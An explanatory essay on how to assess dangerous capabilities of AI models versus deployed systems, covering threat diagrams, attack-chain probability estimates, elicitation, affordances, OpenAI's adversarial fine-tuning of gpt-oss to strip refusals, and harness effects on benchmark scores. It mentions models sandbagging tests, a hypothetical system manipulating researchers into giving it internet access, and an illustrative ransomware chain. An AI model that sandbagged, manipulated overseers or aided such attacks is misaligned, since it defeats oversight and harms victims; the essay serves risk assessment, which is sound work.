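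The diagram also helps with what BIML calls recursive pollution, which its press release *Machine Learning Think Tank Warns of Serious Risks With Large Language Models* (2024) ranks among the two biggest risks. Models produce errors, people publish them on the web, and the makers of later models collect them as training data. The diagram shows this as a path from the ninth component back to the first. McGraw and colleagues had already described such loops in 2020, citing a rumor that the early Google Translate had learned from its own translations.

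On the Shostack + Friends Blog, Shostack noted that the 2020 analysis listed risks for the components but didn't analyze the data flows. He was also unsure where some risks belonged, such as which problems to consider under "data confidentiality" and which under "storage". He thought the work was more useful as an analysis than as a tool for producing new analyses, although somebody could build such a tool from it.

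The web shop could fill in little of this diagram, which may be the most important finding for it. McGraw told Decipher, a security news site, that four of the nine components are inside a black box, where the model's vendor makes the decisions about risk. BIML assigns 23 of its 81 risks to this black box. A shop that rents a model can't check whether somebody poisoned the training data, so it has to rely on the vendor. In an interview with Rik Farrow for the computing association USENIX, McGraw proposed that regulators make vendors disclose what went into a model, much as food companies list ingredients on a can.

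But the diagram stops at outputs, so it offers little help with the phishing email. "Output integrity", one of the ten top risks from 2020, refers to an attacker who gets between the system and the world and changes the output, whereas the phishing email reaches the user exactly as the model wrote it. BIML warns in its press release that people will use generated fakes to mislead voters, but that harm happens beyond the diagram's last component. The 2024 analysis also says that securing a system which merely uses a language model still requires a detailed look at that system's own design.

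The team could also draw the model's internal structure, with a box for each layer of calculation that a prompt passes through. Each box would have an exact definition but no known function, unlike the search page, basket and checkout in the shop's program. In the interview with Farrow, McGraw said that researchers know the theory and the code of these networks but still don't know how they do what they do. Two models with the same layers and different training data would have identical diagrams, even if only one could write a working computer virus.

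### Whether to assess the model or the system

The failed diagram could mean either that assessors need a different method for models or that they shouldn't assess models on their own. Khlaaf takes the second position. Developers of self-driving cars define the conditions in which a car should work properly, called its operational design domain. A car that is safe on a highway in clear weather may be dangerous in a city or in snow, so any claim that it is safe has to specify the conditions. General-purpose models have no such domain. Khlaaf argues that this makes their risks intractable to evaluate because they have too many possible applications.

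She would instead assess each intended use separately, even when several fields share a risk, because its causes and consequences may differ. Her framework lists 17 sample fields, from conservation to law. The assessor then considers who is involved, how they interact with the system, which groups it might treat unfairly, and what the organization has to protect. She compares this to aviation, where authorities certify a particular aircraft design against particular requirements and have no procedure for a generic vehicle that might go anywhere.

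Established practice in other dangerous industries supports her. For six decades, companies in fields such as nuclear power and defense have written safety cases, which *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (2025) describes as structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a given context. Ryan and McDermid (2024), in *Will the real Operating Domain please stand up?*, argue that every safety case should describe where the system will operate. A blog post called *AI Safety Is a Category Error* gives the simpler example of a program that can answer only "hot dog" or "not hot dog", however capable the model inside it is.

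Narayanan and Kapoor reach a similar conclusion by considering misuse. A model can't distinguish a phishing email from a marketing email without information about what the user will attach to it, so the model's maker could prevent phishing only by making the model refuse to write emails. Likewise, a model can't determine whether a question is homework. They would therefore put most defenses where attacks arrive, with tools such as email scanners and lists of malicious web addresses.

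They allow a few exceptions. Sexual images of children are harmful whatever anyone does with them, so it makes sense to train models to refuse such requests. They originally made the same exception for intimate images of adults who haven't consented, but withdrew it after a reader objected that a model can't determine whether they consented. They still think it reasonable for a maker to block all intimate images, because people lose much less from that than from a ban on emails. By this reasoning, restricting a model can be worthwhile even when it lacks context, as long as refusing too much does little harm, so their title is stronger than their argument here.

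Cullen (2024), in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, objects to such blanket statements. He thinks some safety measures belong in the model and others in the system or its surroundings, and that choosing between them takes careful judgment.

The main reason to assess a model before release is that all its deployments share its abilities. If a model can plan a break-in to a computer network, every company that uses it has to consider that ability, and it would be wasteful for each to discover it separately. The maker can also run the test while it can still delay the release or change the model. Once it has published a model for download, nobody can recall every copy.

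Narayanan and Kapoor's own argument depends on what models can do. In 2024 they wrote that instructions for making pathogens were readily available online, and that the harder steps for would-be bioterrorists would be obtaining materials, growing cultures and spreading the result. They accepted that AI could help with those steps too. Testers have to find out whether a given model does, and an answer from 2024 may be wrong for a later model.

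They would keep red teaming, in which testers deliberately try to get harmful results from a model, but change its purpose. They would have testers assume that somebody could misuse the model and find out what new things attackers can do with it, so that others have time to prepare. For example, a model might be able to automate a whole attack, from searching social media for a victim to hiding the evidence afterwards. They want outsiders to lead this work, because a company that looks hard enough may find a danger it can't fix.

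This is an assessment of capabilities, so the remaining disagreement is mostly about what a company may conclude from one. Testing the model alone can't show that the web shop's assistant will pay refunds only to the right people. Khlaaf is right about that, as are Narayanan and Kapoor, and the mistake they describe is still common. In March 2026, Nagaraja and Bahsi wrote in *Where Do LLM-based Systems Break?* that security analyses of language models often isolate the model's behavior from the system around it.

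Khlaaf's proposal has a practical weakness, though. An airline can't carry passengers in an aircraft until an authority has certified the design, but a shop can usually connect a model to its payment system without asking anyone. By the time anyone assesses that use, if anyone does, the maker has already released the model, so the assessment comes too late to help the maker decide whether to release it.

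### Two sets of documents under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act requires documents about both the model and the system, and these documents differ in the same way as the diagrams of the bare model and the web shop.

Annex IV lists what the provider of a high-risk AI system, such as a program that filters job applications, must document. The provider has to state the system's intended purpose, describe how it interacts with outside hardware and software, and explain how its own software components build on or feed into one another. The documentation also has to cover the user interface, the arrangements for human oversight, and the unintended outcomes that are foreseeable given the intended purpose. An engineer could draw most of a data-flow diagram from this, although Annex IV doesn't mention trust boundaries. Stettinger's *Trustworthiness Assurance Assessment for High Risk AI Based Systems*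 applies the operational design domain to these systems. This is possible because each of them has a stated purpose.

Under Annex XI, the maker of a general-purpose model describes the tasks the model should perform and the type and nature of the systems that others could build it into. The maker also gives the number of parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), the input and output formats, the rules for acceptable use, and details of the training process, data, computing power and energy. These details would fill in a good part of BIML's nine-component diagram, but an engineer couldn't learn from them which databases the model will read or what it will have permission to change.

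Makers of models with systemic risk must add their evaluation methods and results and, "where applicable", describe any adversarial testing and the system architecture. The wording about architecture is nearly the same as in Annex IV, but a model released on its own may have no surrounding software to describe.

The two annexes probably wouldn't require anyone to describe how the model in the web shop's refund assistant connects to the shop's order database and refunds. The model's maker would normally have to prepare the documents in Annex XI, but Annex IV covers high-risk systems, and an ordinary customer service assistant isn't one.

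## Replacing the system with a chain of steps to harm

Although a model's maker can't diagram the systems its customers will build, it can map out the steps someone would have to take to do harm with the model's help, which is called a risk scenario. In the phishing example, the scenario continues past the model's output to an employee opening the attachment, a step the fourteen questions didn't cover.

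NIST's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), draft guidance from the US standards agency, recommends that makers write down such paths before they train a model. Each "threat profile" identifies who might misuse the model, the chain of tasks that leads to harm, how the model's capabilities relate to each task, and the harm itself. The guidance is voluntary and may never have been finalized. Digital Policy Alert's *National Institute of Standards and Technology updated guidelines on managing misuse risk*, an entry in a tracker of technology regulation, lists the close of the public consultation in March 2025 as the latest step.

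### Building a chain

The assessor first chooses an actor and a harm. Suppose two criminals want to extort money from a mid-sized company by encrypting its files. They must complete five steps. The numbers in this example are invented.

| Step | Success rate without AI | Most that a perfect model could multiply the result by |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Find an employee to target | 0.9 | 1.1 |
| 2. Get her to open an attachment | 0.5 | 2 |
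| 3. Get the attached program past the antivirus software | 0.2 | 5 |
| 4. Spread from her laptop to the file server | 0.6 | 1.7 |
| 5. Encrypt the files before anyone notices | 0.5 | 2 |

An attempt succeeds only if every step does, so the assessor multiplies the rates:

0.9 × 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.027, or 2.7%

The third step stops the largest share of the attempts that reach it, so it is the bottleneck. The assessor then asks what a model would add at each step. If the model raises the third step's success rate from 0.2 to 0.6, the overall rate triples to 8.1%. If it makes the first step certain to succeed, the overall rate only reaches 3.0%. Raising a step's rate from p to q multiplies the overall rate by q/p. Since q can't exceed 1, improving a single step can multiply the overall rate by at most 1/p, shown in the last column of the table.

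The maker should therefore start by testing the third step. It can't send malware to a real company, but it can ask the model to alter a harmless program until antivirus software in a closed laboratory no longer recognizes it. NIST calls such a test a safe proxy, and also describes tests that are deliberately easier than the real task. If a model fails one of these easier tests, it will probably fail at the real task too, but it may be harmless even if it passes.

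However, testing only the bottleneck can miss the combined effect of improvements across the chain. Suppose a model makes the first step certain and improves each of the other rates by a fifth, to 0.6, 0.24, 0.72 and 0.6. The overall rate more than doubles, to 6.2%. A team that tested only the third step would see that step's rate rise from 0.2 to 0.24 and might conclude that little had changed.

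### What the multiplication assumes

The calculation is valid only if each rate is conditional on the earlier steps. The fourth rate, 0.6, is the share of attempts that reach the file server among those that passed the antivirus software, not a rate for criminals in general.

This matters when a model changes who reaches the later steps. Criminals who pass a difficult third step without help are probably skilled, which may be why 60% of them also pass the fourth. If a model triples the third step's success rate, two-thirds of the attempts that reach the fourth step would previously have failed. If only 30% of those attempts pass the fourth step, the average rate for that step falls to 40%, and the overall rate is 5.4% instead of the 8.1% it would be if the fourth step's rate stayed at 60%. An assessor who changes only the third step's rate may therefore overestimate what the model adds.

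A bigger problem arises if the model makes a different path possible. It might imitate the managing director's voice well enough for the criminals to phone an employee and have her transfer the money. They would need to find the right employee (0.9), convince her (0.4) and collect the money before the bank stops the payment (0.5), so this path has an 18% chance of success. Because it involves no malware, the test of the third step would show no improvement, and the original chain would still give 2.7%.

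Alternatives that the assessor knows about are easier to handle. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, a report from the research organization SaferAI, allow several techniques within one step. If an attacker can try two independent techniques, A and B, the step succeeds with probability

P(A) + P(B) − P(A)P(B)

With two ways past the antivirus software, each with a rate of 0.2, the third step's rate is 0.36 and the overall rate is 4.9%. But the assessor has to think of the second technique before the formula can include it.

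### Finding the bottlenecks in real attacks

Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, looked for bottlenecks in attacks that had really happened. They work at Google DeepMind and took their steps from a seven-stage chain by the defense company Lockheed Martin:

1. reconnaissance, or gathering information about the target
2. weaponization, or preparing the malicious program
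3. delivery
4. exploitation of a weakness
5. installation
6. command and control, or communicating with the program
7. actions on objectives, such as stealing or encrypting files

Rodriguez and colleagues reviewed more than 12,000 attempts to use AI in cyberattacks, along with records of other incidents, and selected seven types of attack, including phishing, malware and SQL injection. They then asked ten of Google's offensive security experts about thirteen especially damaging attacks from 2010 onward. For each stage of an attack, the experts estimated how many days of work and how much money a Google security expert of median skill would need to repeat it without AI. The researchers converted the days into dollars and counted a stage as a bottleneck if it made up at least 10% of the total cost.

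Weaponization was a bottleneck in nine of the attacks and took 36% of the resources on average. Reconnaissance was a bottleneck in seven and took an average of 19%. The sample is small, so a single case can change these averages a great deal. For example, the last stage cost $525,000 on average with the 2020 SolarWinds attack included and $16,500 without it.

A bottleneck here is an expensive stage, whereas in the five-step example it was a stage that usually fails. An expensive stage can still be reliable, since an attacker may spend months on a program that then works nearly every time. Rodriguez and colleagues chose costs because they think the main danger of advanced AI in this field is that it could make difficult attacks cheap. Their percentages therefore can't simply replace the success rates in a multiplication.

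The tests consisted of 50 unpublished challenges, each aimed at a skill needed for at least one bottleneck. In each challenge, the model had to find hidden text in a simulated computer system using at most 30 commands. An experimental version of Gemini 2.0 Flash solved 11 of them: both of the trivial ones, 4 of the 8 easy ones, 4 of the 28 medium ones and 1 of the 12 hard ones. Its success rate was highest for avoiding detection (40%) and lowest for exploiting vulnerabilities (about 6%). It often got command syntax wrong or kept trying small variations of a failed approach.

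Rodriguez and colleagues concluded that this model couldn't give attackers breakthrough capabilities. They also noted that other evaluations had paid little attention to avoiding detection, the area where the model did best. The scores are from early 2025 and are a poor guide to newer models, but a maker can repeat the procedure. Deciding what a score means for an attack remains difficult. A model that solves 40% of the challenges about avoiding detection doesn't necessarily raise an attacker's success rate at that stage to 40%, or cut the cost by that much.

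### From a test score to expected harm

Murray and colleagues try to bridge this gap by asking experts. They also extend the calculation beyond a single attempt:

expected yearly harm = number of attackers × attempts per attacker per year × probability of success × damage per success

Suppose 100 groups like the two criminals each make 20 attempts a year, and each success costs the victim $200,000. At a success rate of 2.7%, they would succeed 54 times a year and cause $10.8 million in damage. A model that triples the third rate would raise the damage to $32.4 million, if nothing else changes.

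A model can also increase the damage without improving any step. In an example from NIST, a model automates a task that used to take 20% of an attacker's time, so the attacker can make 25% more attempts. The 100 groups would then make 2,500 attempts a year instead of 2,000, and the damage would reach $13.5 million. NIST adds that the real effect could be smaller if the additional targets are harder to attack, or larger if faster attacks attract more criminals.

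Murray and colleagues built nine models of this kind, from amateur phishing to espionage by the most capable states. They took the steps from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalog that sorts attackers' methods into 14 broad tactics. For each scenario, they estimated the harm without significant help from AI, using past incidents and expert reviews. They then estimated how each factor would change if attackers had an AI model that could solve tasks up to a certain difficulty. The tasks came from Cybench, a set of 40 puzzles from hacking competitions, and BountyBench, a set of 40 real vulnerabilities from programs that pay people to report them.

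This takes a lot of expert time. A scenario with ten factors and five levels of difficulty requires 50 estimates from each person, each with a range and an explanation. Nine human experts did this for one scenario, a ransomware attack on a small company, and revised their estimates after discussing them. For the other eight scenarios, Murray and colleagues had a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, play five imaginary experts, and one human expert checked the results for implausible values.

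With the best models of October 2025, the estimated harm was above the baseline in seven of the nine scenarios. It fell below the baseline in the other two, espionage and ransomware attacks on large companies. Murray and colleagues give two reasons for the decline. The simulated experts predicted that AI tools would sometimes hinder skilled attackers. Their ranges were also narrower and more symmetric than the baseline's, which lowered the averages. The second reason is an artifact of the estimation method rather than an effect of AI on attacks.

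In the scenario that both groups assessed, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average, but their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. These differences multiply, so the human experts' estimate of the increase in total harm was in some cases more than ten times as large. Since eight of the nine scenarios depend on simulated experts, the totals are weak evidence about the level of risk. Murray and colleagues call the totals illustrative and advise against using the exact numbers for decisions. They publish the numbers so that other experts can identify which estimates they disagree with, which they couldn't do from a verdict of "high risk".

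### Comparing the chain with a data-flow diagram

The parts of a chain roughly correspond to those of a data-flow diagram.

| Data-flow diagram | Chain of steps |
|---|---|
| Element | Step |
| Arrow for data that moves | Arrow to the next thing the attacker must do |
| External entity, whose inner workings the team ignores | Actor, whose skills and resources the assessor describes |
| Trust boundary | Bottleneck |
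| STRIDE questions for each type of element | What the model adds at each step |
| A rule that every data store needs a writer and a reader | No rule for finding missing paths |

Trust boundaries and bottlenecks both help a team decide where to spend its time, but the team has less control over a bottleneck. Fabrikam's designers can decide what their server accepts from the salespeople's laptops. A bottleneck is a step that attackers currently find difficult. The model's maker didn't put it there and usually can't strengthen it, and a better model may remove it.

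The last row shows the most serious difference. Fabrikam's designers could see from their diagram that nobody read the results database. A chain allows a similar check, because each step has to supply what the next one needs. If the criminals encrypt the server before they have a way to reach it, the assessor has left out a step. This check can find a missing step in a known path, but it can't reveal a path nobody thought of, such as the phone call from the imitation managing director. The assessor has five questions to answer about the ransomware path, but can't calculate how many other paths there are.

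Murray and colleagues relied heavily on judgment to choose their scenarios. Five levels of attacker, four groups of targets and the seven types of attack in their starting list give 140 possible scenarios. They kept nine that were realistic, common in the past and different from one another, and in which they expected AI to help. The last condition is sensible because each scenario takes so much work, but it excludes any scenario where AI would help unexpectedly. They acknowledge that entirely new kinds of AI-enabled attack would need a different approach. A known kind of attack is also a problem if nobody attempts it today, because the baseline to be multiplied is zero.

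Murray and colleagues considered using attack trees, which show many alternative paths to the same goal. But to draw a tree, they would have had to treat a particular network as typical of all the targets. Data about particular networks is scarce, and a tree with many branches would have required too many estimates. The assessor knows the victim's network no better than the AI model's future deployments, so a system model is missing for both. Murray and colleagues instead use broad tactics, which don't require describing a network, but each scenario then follows a single path, apart from the alternatives within a step.

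### Whether a few severe scenarios are enough

A maker may be able to decide which tests to run from a handful of severe scenarios, without a complete list of paths to harm. For chemical and biological weapons, NIST suggests choosing representative scenarios with different scales of harm, then ranking them by how severe the harm would be, how much the model adds to what the actor could already do, and how likely the model is to help the actor past the remaining barriers. The maker needs detailed threat profiles mainly when its model might offer more than malicious actors can already get elsewhere.

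The best argument for this approach is that many paths share a step. If every route to a certain weapon requires difficult laboratory work, the maker can test whether the model helps with that work without having to imagine every group that might attempt it. A model that doesn't help with a necessary step can't remove that bottleneck from any path, including those nobody has written down. The DeepMind survey gives this argument some support in cybersecurity, since weaponization was a bottleneck in nine of the thirteen attacks.

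But the argument covers only paths that pass through the tested step. A model that can't get a program past antivirus software may still be good at imitating voices. The approach is therefore more convincing for weapons that require particular materials and skills than for cybercrime, where criminals can get the same money in many ways. According to NIST, many of the most serious cyber scenarios may involve large increases in the number or success of attacks. A maker that studies only a few spectacular attacks could miss the combined harm of thousands of small ones.

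A few scenarios can justify running a test, and a high score is a good reason to investigate further. A low score is reassuring only about the paths that need the tested skill. Murray and colleagues could not estimate the change in total cyber risk from nine detailed scenarios, and they say doing so would take many more models. NIST recommends that makers keep adding threat profiles as they learn of new kinds of misuse and explain why they consider the list adequate. Others can then examine that judgment and may spot a missing path, but there is still no rule for deciding when the list is complete.

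### Drawing controllers and feedback

Safety engineers can also draw a system using system-theoretic process analysis (STPA). According to *From Silos to Systems* (2024), Nancy Leveson and John Thomas developed it because safety depends on how software, physical parts and people interact, which engineers can't learn by examining each part alone. The analyst draws the controllers (people or programs that give commands), what they control, and the feedback they receive. For each command, the analyst asks whether it would be dangerous to give it, leave it out, give it at the wrong time or stop it too soon.

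In the web shop, the assistant controls refunds, and a manager who receives a daily report can switch the assistant off. If the report leaves out refunds below a hundred euros, the manager can't see that the assistant keeps paying fifty euros to the wrong people. A chain that starts with a malicious actor would probably miss this, because no attacker is involved. The set of questions is also fixed, as in STRIDE per element, so the analyst can tell which commands still need attention.

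To draw this, the analyst has to know or assume that the assistant can issue refunds and that a manager reads a report about them. Mylius (2025), in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, likewise started from a scenario that others had already described. He found that the method can identify causes that a less structured analysis may miss, and he suggests using it alongside capability tests. The analysis also requires some agreement about what counts as unsafe, which is easy to reach for an airplane that might crash but harder for many AI products.

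The maker can draw one part of the system before it has any customers. Its own staff choose the training data, decide whether to release the model and watch for abuse afterwards, and *From Silos to Systems* counts data curators, executives and regulators among the people who shape an AI system. If the maker drew these people as controllers, it might discover, for example, that the staff who receive reports of abuse have no way to get the model withdrawn. The drawing still wouldn't show whether the web shop's manager will see the small refunds.

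## Testing the model under the strongest plausible deployment

Risk scenarios help a model's maker decide which skills to test. Each test also needs a setup, with particular tools and a particular harness, and the maker can't copy setups that its customers haven't built yet. It can instead build one setup at least as strong as any real deployment is likely to be. If the model can't break into a computer network there, it shouldn't be able to do so as the web shop's refund assistant.

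### How one test can cover many deployments

The 20 optional tools in the earlier example allowed more than a million combinations, too many to test individually. But a model with all 20 tools can ignore the ones it doesn't need, so one test with all of them could cover every combination.

In symbols, let s(d) be the highest success rate that skilled people could get from the model at some harmful task in deployment d, and let T be the test setup. The argument assumes that T offers the model everything that any real deployment offers, including tools, harness, computing power and extra training. It also assumes that giving a model more never lowers the success rate it can reach. It follows that

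s(d) ≤ s(T) for every deployment d

If s(T) is too low to worry about, so is the success rate in every deployment, and the maker knows this without diagramming any of them. A high s(T) is much less informative, because a model that breaks into networks when it has a command line and a week of computing time may be harmless in a chat window.

Testers can't observe s(T) directly, though. They observe a score, m, which may be lower because they wrote a poor prompt, a tool crashed or the model held back. Both m and s(d) are at most s(T), but either could be larger than the other. To conclude anything about s(d) from m, the testers need grounds for thinking m is close to s(T). Researchers call the work of raising m towards s(T) elicitation.

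The gap explains a disagreement about OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company's policy on dangerous capabilities. The April 2025 version regards any one-time elicitation as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling" on what may emerge in real use. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that the whole point of the tests is to find an upper bound. OpenAI's wording is accurate about m, but a company that wants to rule out a danger needs an upper bound on s(T), which m alone doesn't provide.

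Chance makes the gap wider, because a model that fails all 100 attempts in a test could still have a true success rate of about 3%, the upper end of a 95% confidence interval. An attacker with 100 independent attempts at that rate would have a 95% chance of succeeding at least once.

### Affordances

AI researchers call the tools, access, permissions and resources that a deployment gives a model its affordances. In 2023, Sharkey, Ní Ghuidhir and colleagues, in *A Causal Framework for AI Regulation and Auditing*, used the idea to separate three senses of "capability":

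- Absolute capabilities are everything a system could do given any affordances at all. A chatbot that nobody has loaded from storage still has the absolute capability to chat.
- Contextual capabilities are what it can do now, with the affordances it has. Without an internet connection, it can't browse the web.
- Reachable capabilities also include what it could do after obtaining more affordances from its current position. A model that can't add two six-digit numbers may be able to browse to an online calculator.

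Paying a fifty-euro refund is a contextual capability of the web shop's assistant. If the assistant could persuade an employee to raise the limit, larger refunds would be reachable. A test setup therefore has to cover the affordances a deployment might acquire as well as those it starts with. Sharkey and colleagues describe an extreme case in which a very capable system can communicate only with its researchers, through a single terminal, and manipulates them into connecting it to the internet. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025), which still uses their concept, raises the same concern about users who don't know enough to refuse.

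No test can give a system every imaginable affordance, so testers can't measure its absolute capabilities in full. Sharkey and colleagues warn that behavioral tests can show that a system has an absolute capability but can't conclusively show that it lacks one. Testers therefore use the strongest setup they consider plausible, and the strength of their conclusion depends on that judgment.

### Choosing a setup

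The UK AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* describes the usual techniques for drawing out a model's capabilities. Testers can write prompts that encourage the model to plan or to divide up a task. They can give it a command line, a programming tool or internet access, and a harness that guides it through repeated attempts. They can also generate several answers and keep the best, or have several copies of the model criticize one another's work. According to the institute, research has found that such techniques can improve performance as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute. A team that skips them may therefore get results closer to those of a model trained with much less compute.

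Each addition to the test takes more work or resources. A model with internet access can look up the answers to a published test, so the testers have to find and block the pages that contain them. Extra attempts and longer reasoning use more computing time. Fine-tuning, which is further training of a finished model, requires suitable data and specialist staff. Sharkey and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning can give an approximate upper bound on what prompting alone could achieve, which may save a long search for the best prompt. But it can also create a more dangerous model than the one the company plans to release, and they recommend assessing the risks of such experiments beforehand as models become more capable.

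A setup can also be too strong. If the model succeeds only with a harness and a budget that no attacker could obtain, the maker may withhold a useful product for no benefit. The AI Security Institute therefore relates its experiments to attackers who vary in technical skill, knowledge of the subject and access to computing power. The two criminals in the ransomware example might write good prompts and download a free harness. An intelligence agency could build its own harness and, if it had the model's weights, fine-tune the model.

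### The European code and company policies

The European Union has turned parts of this reasoning into commitments. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* is part of the 2025 Code of Practice, a voluntary way for makers of general-purpose models to comply with the AI Act. The chapter applies only to the most advanced models, not to systems, but its signatories recognize that they should consider the software around a model and the computing power available when it runs, as far as these are reasonably foreseeable.

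The chapter treats affordances as a possible source of risk, alongside capabilities and propensities. Its list combines affordances with other circumstances, so it is broader than the 2023 definition. The list includes access to tools, computing power and physical systems, the level of human oversight, the number of users, and how easily somebody could remove the model's guardrails.

Signatories promise to use at least state-of-the-art elicitation. They must minimize the risk that they underestimate the model or that it deceives its testers, for example by deliberately doing badly. At a minimum, they must match the elicitation abilities of the malicious actors in the relevant risk scenario. They must also match the model's expected context of use, for instance by using an equivalent harness and the same tools. They learn about this context from the integrations they plan or are considering.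 They also look at integrations used for similar models, if they know of them and can't rule out that their own model will be used in a similar way.

This minimum is too weak to support the inference, which requires a test setup as strong as every real deployment. Under the Code, makers need only match certain attackers and the deployments they plan or know about. They also commit to keeping a detailed description of how their model fits into AI systems, but again only "insofar as the Signatory is aware of such information".

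Companies' own policies contain similar promises. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by METR, which tests AI models, lists full elicitation among the elements the policies share. Full elicitation is described there as an intention to run evaluations that don't underestimate what a model can do. In a later edition, METR counted twelve developers with published policies.

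It is hard to judge whether a company has kept this promise without knowing the details of its tests. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compares what eight developers reported with the Code's requirements. One entry records flexible limits on the amount of text in cyber tests, and results over five attempts in some tests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Outsiders can use these details to see how the test setup falls short of what an attacker might use.

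### OpenAI plays the attacker

An open-weight model needs the most demanding version of the test. Anyone can download it, and its maker can't prevent them from training it further, so the strongest plausible deployment includes fine-tuning by an attacker.

Before OpenAI released its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues tested what a capable attacker could do with it, as they report in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025). They assumed the attacker had technical expertise, good training software, the ability to collect specialized data and a computing budget of at least a million dollars. The attacker couldn't build a comparable model from scratch but could do a lot of additional training on this one. The researchers then took the attacker's role, using OpenAI's own software for reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards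 a model for successful answers.

OpenAI first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests. Its refusal rate fell to nearly 0% without a loss of general ability. In one test on the stages of creating a biological threat, the released model scored zero because it refused to answer, while the version trained for biology beat the expert baseline of about 20%. If OpenAI had tested only the version it planned to publish, it would have measured the refusals and learned little about the model's knowledge of biology.

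For biology, Wallace and colleagues trained gpt-oss to use a web browser and to answer specialist questions. They also had o3, another OpenAI model, put errors into laboratory protocols for gpt-oss to find. For cybersecurity, they gave gpt-oss a command line with security software and 264 challenges from hacking competitions. It also had a browser, so they blocked a list of websites with solutions.

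They compared the results with o3, which OpenAI had already judged to be below its "High" danger level in both fields. In biology, the fine-tuned model scored one point higher than o3 on one of the four internal tests and lower on the rest. On four outside tests, run with the nonprofit SecureBio, it scored about the same as o3 on average and roughly 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek R1, an open-weight competitor, with browsing. It still did worse than human experts at finding errors in protocols.

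The extra training made little difference in cybersecurity. Scores on professional-level challenges rose slightly, within the margin of error, and stayed below o3's. In simulated networks where a model has to carry out a whole attack, every model scored zero without hints. The fine-tuned model did not use its browser in 74% of attempts and often failed for mundane reasons, such as mismanaging its time or giving up early. Wallace and colleagues also tried training on successful examples and having the model choose among several possible next moves. None of these methods would have brought it up to o3's level.

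OpenAI concluded that releasing the model would add little risk, and the study contributed to its decision to release it. The study provides stronger evidence than a test of the released version alone, because competent researchers tried to make the model dangerous. But they acknowledge that they may not have made it as dangerous as it could be. Their training sets were small, their harness was simple, and they didn't put back the biology documents that OpenAI had filtered out of the original training data.

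Repeated attempts could also help an attacker. Wallace and colleagues estimate that the model would need 367 attempts at each professional challenge to solve 75% of them. That many attempts might be acceptable to a well-funded group searching open-source code on its own computers, but would probably deter an intruder trying to stay unnoticed on a live network.

The researchers compared gpt-oss with rival open-weight models but didn't fine-tune those rivals, so they underestimated what attackers could already do with them. This error is on the cautious side because it makes gpt-oss look more dangerous by comparison. The researchers also warn against relying only on such comparisons, because a series of releases could each add a little risk and together reach a dangerous level.

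The argument depends on the model doing badly, so it becomes harder to use as models improve. A year later, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that, based on internal tests and expert assessments, it couldn't rule out critical cyber capabilities in its upcoming model Astra. A company in that position needs other reasons to consider a release safe, such as limits on who can use the model.

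### How much a harness can change a score

Wallace and colleagues gained little by changing the harness, but other tests have produced very different results. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar puzzle games whose rules and goals players have to work out for themselves. The score depends on how efficiently they solve each level compared with humans. The games aren't dangerous, but they show how much a model's score can depend on the software around it.

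*OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published in September 2026 by ARC Prize, which runs the test, reports results for two harnesses. In the standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness uses OpenAI's own features, which keep the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condense long conversations so that the model can continue from earlier work. ARC Prize ran both harnesses at several reasoning effort settings, which control how much the model thinks before it acts.

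| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

Astra scored 34 points higher in OpenAI's harness with no reasoning effort than in the standard harness with maximum effort, a gap that TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* also highlights. The best result cost less too, about $19,000 compared with $26,000, so a real user would have little reason to choose the weaker setup.

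More effort can also lower a score. In the standard column, Astra scored half as much with low effort as with none. Testers therefore have to try several combinations of settings and use the best result, rather than turn every setting up to its maximum.

OpenAI had found a similar effect two months earlier with an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each time. The harness also deleted the oldest messages once the history became too long. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarized the history instead, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced about a sixth as much output. OpenAI has an interest in higher scores, but ARC Prize's later runs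 with Astra supported OpenAI's point about memory.

ARC Prize reports both results because they measure different things. The standard harness puts every company's model in the same minimal setup, which makes comparisons fair. The Provider Adapter harness shows what a model can do with the features its maker designed for it. Somebody looking for an upper bound needs the best harness an attacker could obtain, so a fair comparison is of little use to them. TNW admits that its early coverage compared Astra's 99.9% in one harness with Sol's 7.8% in the other.

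### Stronger setups after the test

A test setup that covers every deployment today may not do so next year, because someone, not necessarily the model's maker, may write a better harness or connect the model to a new tool. Strands Agents, a developer of software for AI agents, claims in *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* that its harness raised the score of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 from 30.16% to 99.95%. The vendor is reporting on its own product, and the two scores may come from different sets of games. If the claim is correct, an outsider more than tripled the model's score without changing the model.

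One reply is to leave a safety margin, which the Code requires to account for possible under-elicitation and for improvements after the assessment. Each company chooses the size, which is hard because a margin that is reasonable for one model and task may be far too small or too large for another. At low reasoning effort, Astra's score rose more than fivefold when only the harness changed. A maker that considered a score of 60% dangerous and wanted a sixfold margin would have to require a score below 10%, which could hold back many harmless models. On OpenAI's cyber tests in 2025, by contrast, none of the additional methods raised gpt-oss's score by more than four percentage points.

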